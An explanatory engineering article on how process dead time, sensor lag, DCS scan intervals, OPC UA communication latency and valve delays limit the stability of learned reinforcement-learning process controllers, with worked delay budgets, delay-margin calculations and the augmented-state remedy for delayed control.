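# How dead time, sampling rate and communication latency affect learned process controllers

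## Where delay comes from in a plant control loop

A process controller keeps a measured quantity, such as temperature, flow or concentration, close to a target value (the setpoint) by adjusting something that influences it, most often a valve. In chemical plants and refineries, a computer system called a distributed control system (DCS) reads sensors, runs control loops on a fixed schedule and drives valves and pumps. Most of its loops use PID control, which computes the valve position from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Researchers have also begun to train controllers by machine learning. A learned controller, or policy, is a function, usually a neural network, that maps measurements to control actions.

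Every controller acts on somewhat old information, and its corrections take effect somewhat late. If the delay is long compared with the pace of the process, the controller keeps correcting an error that its earlier actions have already dealt with. The controlled variable overshoots, the controller reverses too late, and the loop oscillates. An engineer can retune a PID controller for a longer delay by changing two or three settings, but in a learned controller the timing of the training environment is spread across thousands of network weights. It therefore matters a good deal how much delay the real loop has, where it arises, and how much of it the simulator included.

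### Dead time and lag

Dead time is the time after a control action during which the measured variable does not respond. Its most obvious cause is the transport of material to the sensor. *How Can We Improve Control of Dead Time Dominant Applications?* (McMillan, 2023) describes an extrusion line whose width and thickness gauges stand hundreds of metres downstream of the machine. A correction reaches the gauges after four to eight minutes, depending on the line speed.

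A lag smooths a signal, so the variable starts to move at once but approaches its new value gradually. Measurement lag is this smoothing in a sensor or filter. Engineers use a step test to tell lag from dead time. They put the controller in manual, move the valve by a fixed amount and record the response. With a pure dead time of 20 seconds, the response stays flat for 20 seconds and then jumps to its new value. With a pure lag with a 20-second time constant, it starts rising immediately and covers 63% of the change in 20 seconds and 95% in a minute.

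Most real processes show both. The usual approximation, the first-order-plus-dead-time model, has three numbers: the gain K (the final change in the measured variable per unit of valve movement), the time constant τ and the dead time θ. If the valve moves by Δu at time zero, the measured variable changes by

Δy(t) = 0 for t < θ

Δy(t) = K · Δu · (1 − e^(−(t − θ)/τ)) for t ≥ θ

Control textbooks write the same model as G(s) = K · e^(−θs) / (τs + 1), where s is the Laplace variable. Peter Morgan, an engineer who contributed to McMillan's *Ask the Automation Pros* (2024), simulated a loop with a dead time θ of 20 seconds and a time constant τ of 100 seconds. Suppose the gain K is 2 °C per percent of valve travel. After a 5% step in valve travel, the temperature doesn't change for 20 seconds. It has risen just under 1 °C after 30 seconds and 6.3 °C after two minutes, and it eventually settles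 10 °C above its starting value.

Dead time does far more harm than a single lag, because with a lag the variable starts to move at once, however slightly, and gives the controller something to act on. McMillan (2015) writes in *Tuning and Control Loop Performance*, a textbook for practitioners, that perfect control would be possible with one lag, no dead time and no noise, but that loops without dead time exist only in some models and academic studies.

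Several lags in a row begin to resemble dead time, so the textbook converts part of every time constant except the largest into equivalent dead time. In simulated tests on a process with a dead time of 10 seconds and a time constant of 20 seconds, signal filters of 5, 10 and 20 seconds acted like 2.5, 4 and 6 seconds of extra dead time. In a distillation column, every tray adds a lag, and together the trays produce a dead time of about one-eighth of the sum of their time constants. The dead time θ that an engineer fits to a step test already includes these contributions.

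### From the process to the control system

Fluid reaches a sensor after a time equal to the pipe volume divided by the flow rate, so this part of the dead time grows when production slows down. McMillan describes a batch plant with its pH electrodes in a recirculation line, downstream of a heat exchanger. The residence time in the exchanger and piping delayed the measurement so much that the plant could not cut off the reagent automatically at the end point.

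The sensor adds lag. A sheathed, insulated quarter-inch thermocouple has a time constant of 4.5 seconds without a thermowell, the metal sleeve that protects it from the process. With a thermowell, the assembly has two lags, which are 26 and 4 seconds in a liquid moving at a foot per second and can be 107 and 49 seconds in slow gas. A sensor's lag can also change over time. A new, clean pH electrode has a time constant between 0.25 and 6 seconds, but a coating one millimetre thick can raise it above 100 seconds. The timing in a process model fitted with the clean electrode is then badly wrong, although the process itself has not changed.

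Measuring composition often requires an analyser, which takes a sample, analyses it and reports the result at the end of its cycle. The result is one cycle old when it appears and remains the latest value for another cycle, so its average age is 1.5 cycles. For a chromatograph with a 30-minute cycle, the average age is 45 minutes and the maximum is an hour, plus any time the sample spends in the tubing. If one analyser serves several sample points in turn, McMillan adds half the time it takes to return to the same point.

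The transmitter passes the reading to the DCS, which samples it. In the Emerson user forum thread *DeviceNet*, Dicaire gives 35 to 50 milliseconds as the typical polling time for input and output cards in the company's DeltaV system. Control modules, the blocks of configured logic that contain the control loops, then read the latest value at their own rates. Engineers choose a scan interval, the time between two executions, for each module. Honeywell's *Experion PKS CEE-based Controller Specifications and Models* lists six selectable rates, and an answer in another Emerson forum thread, *what is the cycle time in ms total number of process tasks*, describes a configurable setting for each module.

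Between scans, the DCS holds the last value. A change that occurs just after a scan waits a full interval for a response, and a change just before a scan waits almost no time, which makes the average half an interval. That half covers sampling and holding together, since a held output is fresh at the start of an interval and one interval old at its end. McMillan's formula for the dead time of a digital controller is accordingly

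θ_c = 0.5 · Δt_x + Δt_c + Y · τ_f

where Δt_x is the execution interval, Δt_c the calculation time, τ_f the time constant of the signal filter and Y the fraction of it that acts as dead time. Treating a sampled signal as a delayed one is still an approximation. A pipe delivers every intermediate value, only later, whereas a sampler loses whatever happens between scans and can turn a fast oscillation into an apparently slower and smaller one.

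Small delays also accumulate inside the instrumentation. Emerson's *Fast Control Response Requirement* (2016), a white paper that promotes running the PID calculation inside field devices, describes one such loop that takes 20 milliseconds to read the input, 30 to send it, 30 to calculate and 25 to set the output, for a total of 105 milliseconds. With the slower devices that Emerson lists for comparison, the total is 345 milliseconds. If the PID runs in the DCS instead, the loop needs three messages of about 30 milliseconds each, and a new output may have to wait for the next network cycle because the DCS and the field network are not synchronised. The total often exceeds the 300 milliseconds that some process licensors specify for fast loops, though these delays don't matter for a temperature loop.

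### The detour through a data server

A neural network can run on a computer outside the DCS, as do many model predictive controllers, which use a process model to optimise a series of future moves. It then needs a channel for reading plant data and returning its actions. One common channel is OPC UA, an industrial communication standard. *A Mini Review on the utilization of Reinforcement Learning with OPC UA* (Schindler, Uray and Huber, 2023) explains that an OPC UA server exposes plant values as nodes, which client programs read or write.

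Two intervals govern what such a client receives. The sampling interval sets how often the server checks a value for changes. OPC Foundation's *5.13.1.2 Sampling interval*, a clause of the standard, defines it as a "best effort" rate and states that the system behind the server may update much more slowly, in which case faster sampling gains nothing. The server's sampling and the system's updates are also usually unsynchronised, which adds delay. The publishing interval sets how often the server sends accumulated changes to the client. Under OPC Foundation's *5.14.1.1 Description*, the server sends messages only in response to requests that the client has queued, so a client that queues too few adds latency.

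A control system may sample or publish data at an interval the programmer did not choose. The controller described in PLCnext's *OPC UA® monitored item and subscription* supports only a few sampling rates, so a client that requests 600 milliseconds gets 500. The client library described in OPC Labs' *QuickOPC User's Guide and Reference* uses a publishing interval of 1,000 milliseconds if the programmer sets none. For subsea oil and gas equipment, OPC Foundation's *C.4 Performance* recommends publishing to the DCS every 2 seconds or faster. It expects critical data in under a second and housekeeping data in the one-minute range, so a policy that uses both can receive inputs that differ in age by a minute.

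The learned controller also has its own control interval, the time between two successive decisions. Each action travels back through the server and waits for the next scan of the DCS module that drives the output. Latency is the delay that communication and computation add between sensor, controller and actuator, and jitter is the variation in latency or in the control interval from one step to the next. Jitter and irregular updates cause problems that a constant delay does not. Engineers can measure the connection's latency. In the steel plant system of *Smart Manufacturing* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning, a service does this by constantly writing and reading a heartbeat tag on the OPC UA server.

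The effect of delay also depends on what the controller writes. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes regulatory control, which holds variables at their setpoints, from setpoint scheduling, which adjusts those setpoints for economic reasons. A policy that writes setpoints leaves the fast corrections to PID loops in the DCS. It can tolerate a slower connection, but the process it controls then includes the response time of those loops.

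The valve is the last source of delay in the path. According to typical manufacturer's figures in McMillan's textbook, a 220-square-inch diaphragm actuator with an ordinary positioner has a dead time of 0.3 seconds when filling with air and 1.3 seconds when venting, and needs 6 to 10 seconds for a full stroke. Backlash and friction add a delay that depends on the controller. This delay equals the valve's deadband plus its resolution, divided by the speed at which the controller output changes. A good rotary valve has a deadband of 0.4% and a resolution of 0.2%, so if the output reverses and then changes at 0.05% per second, the valve takes 12 seconds to start moving. A policy that acts in small increments is particularly prone to this delay.

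The intervals below are typical settings or available ranges, and a given plant may differ.

| Element | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DCS scan, liquid pressure loop | 0.1 s (range 0.02–0.5 s) | McMillan |
| DCS scan, liquid flow loop | 0.5 s (0.2–1 s) | McMillan |
| DCS scan, liquid reactor temperature | 5 s (2–15 s) | McMillan |
| DCS scan, distillation column temperature | 10 s (2–30 s) | McMillan |
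| Available module settings, DeltaV | 0.1–60 s | *what is the cycle time in ms total number of process tasks* |
| Available module settings, Honeywell C200 | 0.05–2 s (fast version 0.005–0.2 s) | Honeywell |
| At-line analyser cycle | a few seconds (mass spectrometer) to 30 min (chromatograph) | McMillan |
| OPC UA sampling, one industrial controller | 0.1–5 s | PLCnext |
| Model predictive controller, process settling in 120 min | 30 s | McMillan |

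### What the simulator leaves out

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. At each step t, the policy receives the state x_t, such as a temperature and a concentration, and chooses an action u_t, such as a coolant flow. It then receives a reward r_(t+1), which might be the negative of the squared distance from the setpoint. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected sum of γ^t · r_(t+1) over all steps, where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, gives earlier rewards more weight. Random trials on a running plant are expensive and can be dangerous, so most of the ten industrial applications that Schindler and colleagues reviewed used simulation for at least part of the training.

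Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024), in *PC-Gym*, offer a widely usable example, an open-source collection of simulated reactors, extraction columns and crystallisers. Its processes advance in discrete steps according to

x_(t+1) ~ p(x_(t+1) | x_t, u_t)

which means that the next state depends, apart from chance, only on the present state and the present action. This is the standard Markov decision process of reinforcement learning, and the usual way of running it contains strong assumptions about time. The measurement x_t reaches the policy at the very moment it describes, the action takes effect at that same moment, and every step has exactly the same length. Simulated time also stops while the network computes, an assumption that Riemer and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, call unrealistic. *Handling Delay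 in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the arrangement as turn-based: policy and environment wait for each other, as players do in chess.

A plant keeps running while its controller computes the next action. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) describes a real-time setting in which the environment advances at fixed intervals whatever the policy is doing, and applies a default action if no new one has arrived. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2025) divides the total delay into the delays in observing the system, computing an action and applying it, then rounds the sum up to whole steps. Its experiments use simulated walking robots, but the same division applies to a plant loop.

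A modeller can build dead time into a simulated process, but this enlarges the state, because actions already sent but not yet in effect help determine what happens next. Some researchers leave dead time out on purpose. The policy in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) trains in a delay-free environment although the plant has a constant input delay, and a separate predictor compensates for that delay.

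### A delay budget

The amount of delay depends on the loop. The illustrative budget below uses Morgan's process, whose 20-second dead time includes sensor lag. It assumes that a learned controller on a separate computer moves the valve every 10 seconds, that the DCS and the data server run on 1-second cycles, and that none of these cycles are synchronised. The network and computation figures are guesses.

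| Stage | Assumption | Average (s) | Worst case (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process and sensor | θ = 20 s | 20 | 20 |
| Input card polling | every 50 ms | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| DCS input module | every 1 s | 0.5 | 1 |
| OPC UA sampling | every 1 s | 0.5 | 1 |
| OPC UA publishing | every 1 s | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learned controller | every 10 s | 5 | 10 |
| Network, computation, write-back | assumed | 0.2 | 1 |
| DCS output module | every 1 s | 0.5 | 1 |
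| Valve dead time | 220 sq. in. actuator | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Total loop delay | | 28.0 | 36.4 |

Total loop delay is the sum of dead time, latency and the delay from sampling and holding. It is largest when every wait reaches its maximum at once, which should be rare if the cycles drift relative to each other. But if two cycles have exactly the same period, an offset that produces a long wait can persist until someone restarts one of the systems.

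A PID controller inside the DCS, with the same 1-second scan, would need only the card polling, one module execution and the valve. Its total delay would be 21.3 seconds on average and 22.4 at worst. Moving control outside the DCS adds 6.7 seconds on average, of which 4.5 come from deciding every 10 seconds instead of every second; the network adds little. McMillan suggests starting with a scan interval of 10 to 20% of the total loop dead time, which here means roughly 2 to 4 seconds. Morgan found that 4 seconds did no harm in this loop, but that 10 might be too slow for some applications. Both were writing about PID control. How much delay a given learned controller can tolerate depends on its delay margin, the largest extra constant delay with which its closed loop remains stable.

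The added delay affects fast loops much more. A liquid flow loop may have a total dead time of about one second. Even with a control interval of 1 second, routing signals through the data server would add 2.2 seconds on average, more than tripling the dead time.

A simulator with a 10-second step already includes the learned controller's average hold delay of 5 seconds, because it also holds each action until the next step. If it also models the 20 seconds of process dead time but no other delay, the plant has about 3 seconds of delay that was absent from training, or 6.4 seconds in the worst case. If the simulator omits the dead time too, the average gap is 23 seconds, more than two control intervals.

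## How much added delay a controller can tolerate

Suppose a temperature oscillates regularly around its setpoint, and the controller's corrections set how fast it rises or falls. An immediate correction always opposes the deviation, cooling while the temperature is high and heating while it is low. A correction delayed by a quarter of a cycle opposes the deviation half the time and reinforces it the other half, so it no longer damps the oscillation. A somewhat longer delay makes the oscillation grow. The delay a loop can tolerate therefore depends on how fast it oscillates and how strongly its controller reacts.

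### Phase lag and the delay margin

Engineers express delay as a phase angle, in which one full wave is 360 degrees, or 2π radians. A delay of d seconds shifts a wave of frequency ω (in radians per second) by ω · d radians and leaves its height unchanged. A ten-second delay shifts a wave that lasts 100 seconds by 36 degrees and one that lasts 20 seconds by 180 degrees. A single first-order lag shifts a wave by at most 90 degrees and also shrinks fast waves. The online teaching text *Delay and delay margin* shows that the phase lag from a delay grows with frequency without limit.

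To find out whether an oscillation can sustain itself, follow a wave once around the loop, through the controller, the process and the sensor. In most process loops, slow waves come back larger and fast waves come back smaller. At the crossover frequency ω_c, a wave comes back at its original height. The controller subtracts the measurement from the setpoint, which already amounts to half a cycle. If the rest of the loop delays the wave by another half cycle at ω_c, the wave returns exactly in step with itself and continues indefinitely. The phase margin is the amount by which the loop's phase lag at ω_c falls short of 180 degrees. Extra delay uses up ω_c · d of it, so the delay margin is

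d_max = phase margin / ω_c

with the phase margin in radians. If a stable loop returns every wave smaller than it started, as happens with a weak controller on a stable process, no constant delay can destabilise it.

A higher controller gain usually reduces the delay margin in two ways. It moves the crossover to a higher frequency, where each second of delay adds more phase lag, and it tends to reduce the phase margin. In one exercise in the teaching text, multiplying the gain by ten cuts the delay margin from 3.49 seconds to 0.296. Another example in the text applies proportional control, where the controller output is a gain times the error, to a process with a time constant of one second. The loop is stable at every gain without delay, but with a delay of 0.2 seconds the gain must stay below about 8.4. A policy that trains in a delay-free simulator of such a process can keep raising its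 gain without causing the oscillation that would lower its reward.

### A temperature loop in numbers

Take a heater whose temperature rises by 1.7 °C for each percent of valve travel, with a time constant τ of 55 seconds and a dead time θ of 13 seconds. A PI controller, which is a PID controller without the rate-of-change term, multiplies the error by a gain K_c and adds the accumulated error times K_c/τ_I, where τ_I is the integral time. For the settings, Skogestad and Grimholt (2012), in *The SIMC Method for Smooth PID Controller Tuning*, give the rule

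K_c = τ / (K · (τ_c + θ))

τ_I = the smaller of τ and 4 · (τ_c + θ)

The engineer chooses τ_c, the time constant of the controlled loop, and for tight control the recommended choice is τ_c = θ. Here that makes K_c = 55 / (1.7 × 26) = 1.24 percent per °C and τ_I = 55 seconds. Multiplying controller and process together gives the loop

L(s) = 1.24 · (55s + 1)/(55s) · 1.7 · e^(−13s)/(55s + 1) = e^(−13s)/(26s)

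because the integral time cancels the process time constant. In plain terms, the temperature moves toward the setpoint at a rate equal to the error of 13 seconds ago divided by 26 seconds.

The loop gain at frequency ω is 1/(26ω), so the crossover frequency is 1/26, or 0.0385 radians per second. At that frequency, the integrator adds 90 degrees of phase lag and the dead time adds 13/26 radians, or 28.6 degrees. That leaves a phase margin of 61.4 degrees, or 1.07 radians, and a delay margin of 1.07 × 26 = 27.8 seconds. With that much added delay, the total dead time is 40.8 seconds and the loop oscillates with a period of 2π × 26 = 163 seconds. Di Ruscio (2010), in *On Tuning PI Controllers for Integrating Plus Time Delay Systems*, derives the general result that when τ_c = θ and τ_I = τ, the delay margin is (π − 1) · θ, or 2.14 times the dead time.

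Control deteriorates well before the limit. Solving the loop equation for different amounts of added delay gives the following oscillations after a disturbance.

| Added delay (s) | Period (s) | Height of each peak relative to the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 106 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 115 | 13% |
| 20 | 141 | 52% |
| 27.8 | 163 | 100% |
| 35 | 184 | 155% |

With 20 seconds of added delay, the loop is technically stable, but a disturbance takes several minutes to fade. Engineers require more than stability, and Skogestad and Grimholt give the typical minimums as a phase margin of 30 degrees and a gain margin of 1.7. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain could rise before the loop becomes unstable. This loop no longer meets the gain margin requirement when the added delay exceeds 11 seconds.

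Routing signals outside the DCS added 6.7 seconds to Morgan's loop, and the same delay would use about a quarter of the heater loop's delay margin. A flow loop with a dead time of one second, tuned by the same rule, has a margin of only 2.14 seconds, slightly less than the 2.2 seconds that a data server adds. With that added delay, the flow loop's oscillations would grow slowly until someone retuned the controller.

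The added delay a controller can tolerate depends as much on its tuning as on the process. For a process that ramps instead of settling, such as a tank level, the limit with the SIMC settings is 1.59 times the dead time. Di Ruscio calculated a limit of only 0.56 times the dead time for the older Ziegler–Nichols settings.

### Measurements that refresh at intervals

If the heater's measurement refreshes only every T seconds while the PI controller keeps running on the last value, the half-interval rule treats this as an extra delay of T/2. Skogestad and Grimholt add the same half sampling period to the dead time when they tune a digital controller. Setting T/2 equal to the delay margin of 27.8 seconds gives a longest tolerable refresh interval of about 56 seconds.

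An exact calculation is possible because the error changes in a simple way between refreshes. Let y_k be the deviation from the setpoint at refresh number k, and let T be at least 13 seconds. For the first 13 seconds after a refresh, the process is still responding to the previous value, and for the remaining T − 13 seconds it responds to the new one. Therefore

y_(k+1) = y_k − (13 · y_(k−1) + (T − 13) · y_k) / 26

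Trying a solution of the form y_k = z^k gives

z² − (1.5 − T/26) · z + 0.5 = 0

The deviation dies out if both solutions for z have a magnitude below 1, which holds when T is below 78 seconds. At 78 seconds one solution is −1, so the deviation changes sign at every refresh and the loop oscillates with a period of 156 seconds.

The rule's limit was 22 seconds too low here, partly because holding a value flattens a wave as well as delaying it, and the rule doesn't account for the flattening. At a refresh interval of 56 seconds, the hold reduces the main component of the 163-second oscillation by 18%. The rule can also give a limit that is too high. If the dead time were zero and the loop otherwise unchanged, it would give 82 seconds, when the exact limit would be 52.

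The two calculations agree much better at shorter refresh intervals. The table shows how much additional delay the heater loop can tolerate at each interval.

| Refresh interval (s) | Delay margin left, half-interval rule (s) | Delay margin left, exact (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.8 | 23.3 |
| 20 | 17.8 | 19.5 |
| 30 | 12.8 | 13.0 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 13.0 |

The close match at 30 seconds is partly luck, since the exact margin doesn't fall smoothly. The rule is safe when the interval is below roughly a tenth of the oscillation period, or about 16 seconds here. For longer intervals, an engineer should do the discrete calculation or simulate the loop with its real timing.

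A textbook example in *Computer Control*, by Wittenmark, Åström and Årzén, supports the same conclusion. They convert a continuous controller for a disk-drive arm into a digital one. The frequency ω₀ describes the speed of the controlled arm. At sampling intervals below 0.1/ω₀, the two controllers perform almost identically. At 0.3/ω₀ the arm overshoots slightly more with the digital controller, and at 1.4/ω₀ the loop is unstable. A controller they designed for the 1.4/ω₀ interval worked well, so the limit came from the converted controller rather than from sampling itself.

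### The margin of a neural network

A PI controller reacts in the same proportion to every error, whereas a neural network may react steeply in one region and weakly in another. Suppose a learned policy takes the error and the accumulated error among its inputs, as the policy in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* does. For small deviations around an operating point, its output changes almost in proportion to these inputs, and the two slopes act as the gains of a PI controller. If both are g times the gains of the heater's PI controller, the loop becomes g · e^(−13s)/(26s) and its delay margin is

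d_max = (π/2) · (26/g) − 13

| Local slope relative to the PI controller (g) | Delay margin (s) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68.7 |
| 1 | 27.8 |
| 1.5 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 |

One policy can have all of these margins at different temperatures. Process gain affects the margin in the same way as the policy's slope, so a valve with twice the effect at low flow also cuts the margin to 7.4 seconds there, even if the network's slope is constant.

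How the slope varies depends partly on the network's units. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A network made of such units is piecewise affine, meaning that its input space divides into regions, and within each region the output is a constant plus a fixed gain times the inputs. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes its trained controller for a laboratory pendulum this way. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) analyses a one-variable case in which the policy has two gains, each producing a stability margin, and the policy's margin is the smaller of the two. That margin is a distance from instability without delay, but delay calls for the same caution when the setpoint lies on a boundary between regions, because the slope on one side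 gives little information about the slope on the other.

For a smooth network, an engineer can compute the delay margin at an equilibrium. In *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018) used automatic differentiation to find the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. They combined these with a linear model of the system and increased the delay until one mode of the loop stopped decaying. Their system was a simulated quadcopter, and their 27 networks had learned to imitate the same database of optimal manoeuvres.

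All 27 quadcopter networks were stable at hover without delay, but their delay margins ranged from 0.022 to 0.140 seconds. The three networks with a single hidden layer tolerated the most delay, 0.134 to 0.140 seconds, although they imitated the optimal actions least accurately. Among deeper networks, neither size nor accuracy predicted the margin. Five with the same average imitation error had margins from 0.043 to 0.071 seconds. Although the networks learned by imitation, not by reinforcement learning, and a quadcopter responds far faster than a heater, the result is a reason not to judge a policy's delay tolerance by its training score, because networks can agree closely over a range of states and still have quite different slopes at the point where the system spends most of its time.

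### A policy that switches between two extremes

This analysis is hardest to apply to a policy that only ever opens or closes a valve fully. The slope of such a policy is zero almost everywhere and infinite at the setpoint, so it has no useful linear approximation. A learned policy can come close to this behaviour if its reward penalises deviations but not valve movement.

A simple example is a tank whose level rises at 0.5 cm per second with the inlet valve open and falls at the same rate with it closed. The policy opens the valve when the measured level is below the setpoint and closes it when the level is above. With no delay, the level would stay at the setpoint while the valve switched extremely fast. With a dead time of θ seconds, the level keeps rising for θ seconds after it crosses the setpoint and the policy closes the valve. It peaks 0.5θ cm above the setpoint and takes another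 θ seconds to come back down. The policy then opens the valve, but the level keeps falling for θ seconds and reaches 0.5θ cm below the setpoint before it rises again.

The result is a permanent cycle with

period = 4 · θ

amplitude = ramp rate × θ

Any dead time, however short, produces this oscillation. If the level rises and falls at different rates, the two peaks differ in size and the period is somewhat longer than 4θ.

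At its limit, the heater loop also oscillated with a period four times its total dead time (163 seconds against 40.8), and Di Ruscio finds the same ratio for an integrating process under proportional control. In each case, integration accounts for a quarter of a cycle and the dead time for another quarter. The switching policy sustains the oscillation at every dead time, with an amplitude that depends on the dead time, while a linear loop sustains it only at one critical gain.

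The cycle therefore grows in proportion to the extra latency. The table starts with a dead time of 3 seconds and adds the 2.2 seconds of a data server, then the full 6.7 seconds of the detour with a 10-second control interval. Treating that interval as an average delay is only a rough approximation for a switching policy, because each switch may come anywhere from 0 to 10 seconds late.

| Total dead time (s) | Period (s) | Amplitude (cm) | Throttling distance needed (cm) |
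|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 12.0 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| 5.2 | 20.8 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 9.7 | 38.8 | 4.9 | 3.1 |

A policy can avoid the cycle by reducing the filling or draining rate in proportion to the remaining error once the level is within a certain distance of the setpoint, instead of switching at the setpoint. For the level to settle, this distance must exceed 2/π times the ramp rate times the dead time. The last column lists this minimum distance. If a policy starts reducing the rate 1.2 cm from the setpoint, the level settles with the original 3 seconds of dead time but oscillates with the data server in the loop.

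### Large disturbances

A delay margin describes small deviations around one equilibrium. In *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019) estimate a policy's delay margin by experiment. They point out that stability of a nonlinear system is generally a local property, and caution that delay and gain margins may not fully characterise robustness.

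A delay margin calculated near the setpoint can be misleading, as the tank shows. Suppose its policy changes the level by 0.1 cm per second for each centimetre of error within 1 cm of the setpoint, and opens or closes the valve fully outside that band. Near the setpoint, the loop can tolerate a total dead time of up to π/(2 × 0.1) = 15.7 seconds. It already has 3 seconds of dead time, so the delay margin is 12.7 seconds, and the 2.2 seconds added by a data server would appear safe.

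The loop tolerates an extra 2.2 seconds of dead time when disturbances are small. A larger upset can make it cycle indefinitely, even though the added delay is less than a fifth of the computed delay margin. Suppose an upset leaves the level 5 cm too high. The policy drains the tank at full rate, and the level enters the 2 cm band at 0.5 cm per second. It crosses the band in 4 seconds, but the total dead time is now 5.2 seconds, so it comes out on the other side before the gentler action takes effect. The policy then fills the tank at full rate, and the level crosses back through the band in the same way. It keeps cycling about 1.7 cm on either side of the setpoint, with a period of 20.8 seconds. With the original dead time of 3 seconds, the level would have slowed down inside the band and settled.

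In *Aggressive Online Control of a Quadrotor via Deep Network Representations*, Li, Öztürk and colleagues (2019) computed a delay margin of 63.8 milliseconds for a network at hover. They then simulated a fast manoeuvre with delays of 0, 18 and 36 milliseconds. Control worsened as the delay increased. At 36 milliseconds, little more than half the margin, the quadrotor could neither follow its path nor hover at the end of it. Li and colleagues note that the margin mostly describes stability at hover, so it did not reliably predict stability during the manoeuvre.

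Some stability tests cover disturbances of any size, but their conditions are strict. One in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* guarantees stability for every constant delay, provided that the process is linear and stable by itself and that the policy's slope stays below a certain bound everywhere. The test applies to a policy that acts directly on the delayed state, without the Smith predictor or accumulated error. For a first-order process, the bound is 1/K. For the heater, that is 0.59 percent of valve travel per °C, about half the gain of the PI controller. With a slope that small and no accumulated error, the policy removes less than half of a lasting disturbance.

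## What a delayed measurement hides from a learned controller

The calculations so far showed how much delay a control loop can tolerate with a given policy. How well any policy can control a delayed process also depends on its inputs, and the latest measurement alone is usually not enough.

Without delay, a tank has the Markov property assumed in the usual training simulators, which means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the level is 2 cm too high and the valve positions are known, it makes no difference how the level got there. With delay, the recent past matters, because the latest reading may show a level 2 cm too high even though the policy sent the right correction ten seconds ago. A policy that receives only the reading can't tell this case from an error it has not yet corrected, so it sends the correction again.

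### A tank with one step of delay

Let x(k) be the level error at step k, in centimetres, and u(k) the change in level that the policy orders, so that

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k)

The policy u(k) = −x(k) removes any error in one step. Now suppose that each order takes effect one step late. The tank then follows x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k−1), and the same policy gives

x(k+1) = x(k) − x(k−1)

In the table, the level starts 1 cm too high and no earlier orders are pending.

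| Step | No delay, u = −x | One step of delay, u = −x | Two steps of delay, u = −x | One step of delay, policy with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

With one step of delay, the level oscillates forever with a period of six steps. With two steps of delay, each cycle takes about nine steps and is 3.5 times as large as the one before.

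The one-step column also shows how the Markov property fails. At steps 0 and 1 the level is 1 cm too high, and both times the policy orders a drop of 1 cm. The level is still 1 cm too high after step 0, but it is on target after step 1. The same level and the same action led to different results because at step 1 the order from step 0 had not yet taken effect.

The policy in the last column takes that order into account:

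u(k) = −(x(k) + u(k−1))

The sum in brackets is the level error the tank will have when the new order takes effect. The error is gone at step 2, the earliest the delay allows, and the policy makes no second correction. For a delay of d steps, the policy adds all d pending orders to the measured error.

A policy without memory can also avoid the oscillation by reacting less strongly. If u(k) = −g · x(k), the loop is stable for g below 1 with one step of delay and below 0.618 with two. At g = 0.25 and one step of delay, the level returns without overshoot, but 6% of the error remains after seven steps.

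The gap is smaller when the aim is to hold a level against constant small disturbances. Suppose an independent random disturbance with standard deviation σ changes the level at every step. Without delay, the level error has a standard deviation of σ. With one step of delay, the policy with memory achieves 1.41σ and the best constant g achieves 1.55σ. With two steps, the figures are 1.73σ and 1.97σ. Most of the loss is therefore unavoidable under any policy. A memoryless policy trained with the delay may do tolerably well, but training without delay produces u = −x, which performs very badly when the delay is present.

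### The augmented state

The remedy for the tank works in general. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, reduced decision problems with delays to ordinary problems without delay that differ only in the size of the state space. For a constant delay of d steps, the new state is the augmented state, which consists of the latest received measurement of the state and the actions sent since:

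(x_(t−d), u_(t−d), …, u_(t−1))

When the next measurement arrives, it replaces the old one, the oldest action drops off the list and the newest joins it. *Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2020) separates this transition into two factors: the process's response to the oldest action, which the algorithm has to learn, and the shifting of the list, which is known in advance. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) points out that the best policy for the augmented problem is also the best for the original delayed one.

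Even the best policy may still do worse with delay than without it. Liotet's doctoral thesis, *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), proves that a longer delay lowers the best achievable return. This loss comes from randomness in the process. In a fully predictable process, the augmented state determines the present state exactly, so the optimal return is the same as without delay, apart from differences at the start. The tank's 1.41σ and 1.73σ come from disturbances that occurred after the latest measurement.

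The result holds only under conditions that a plant can easily violate. The delay must be constant and known. If it varies, the state must at least include the age of the measurement, as it does in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023). The list must also contain the actions that reached the process, which differ from those the policy requested when the DCS limits a valve's speed or an operator takes over for a minute. When operators hand a loop over to the policy, the first few entries should therefore be the previous controller's moves. In simulation, Liotet fills these entries with random actions.

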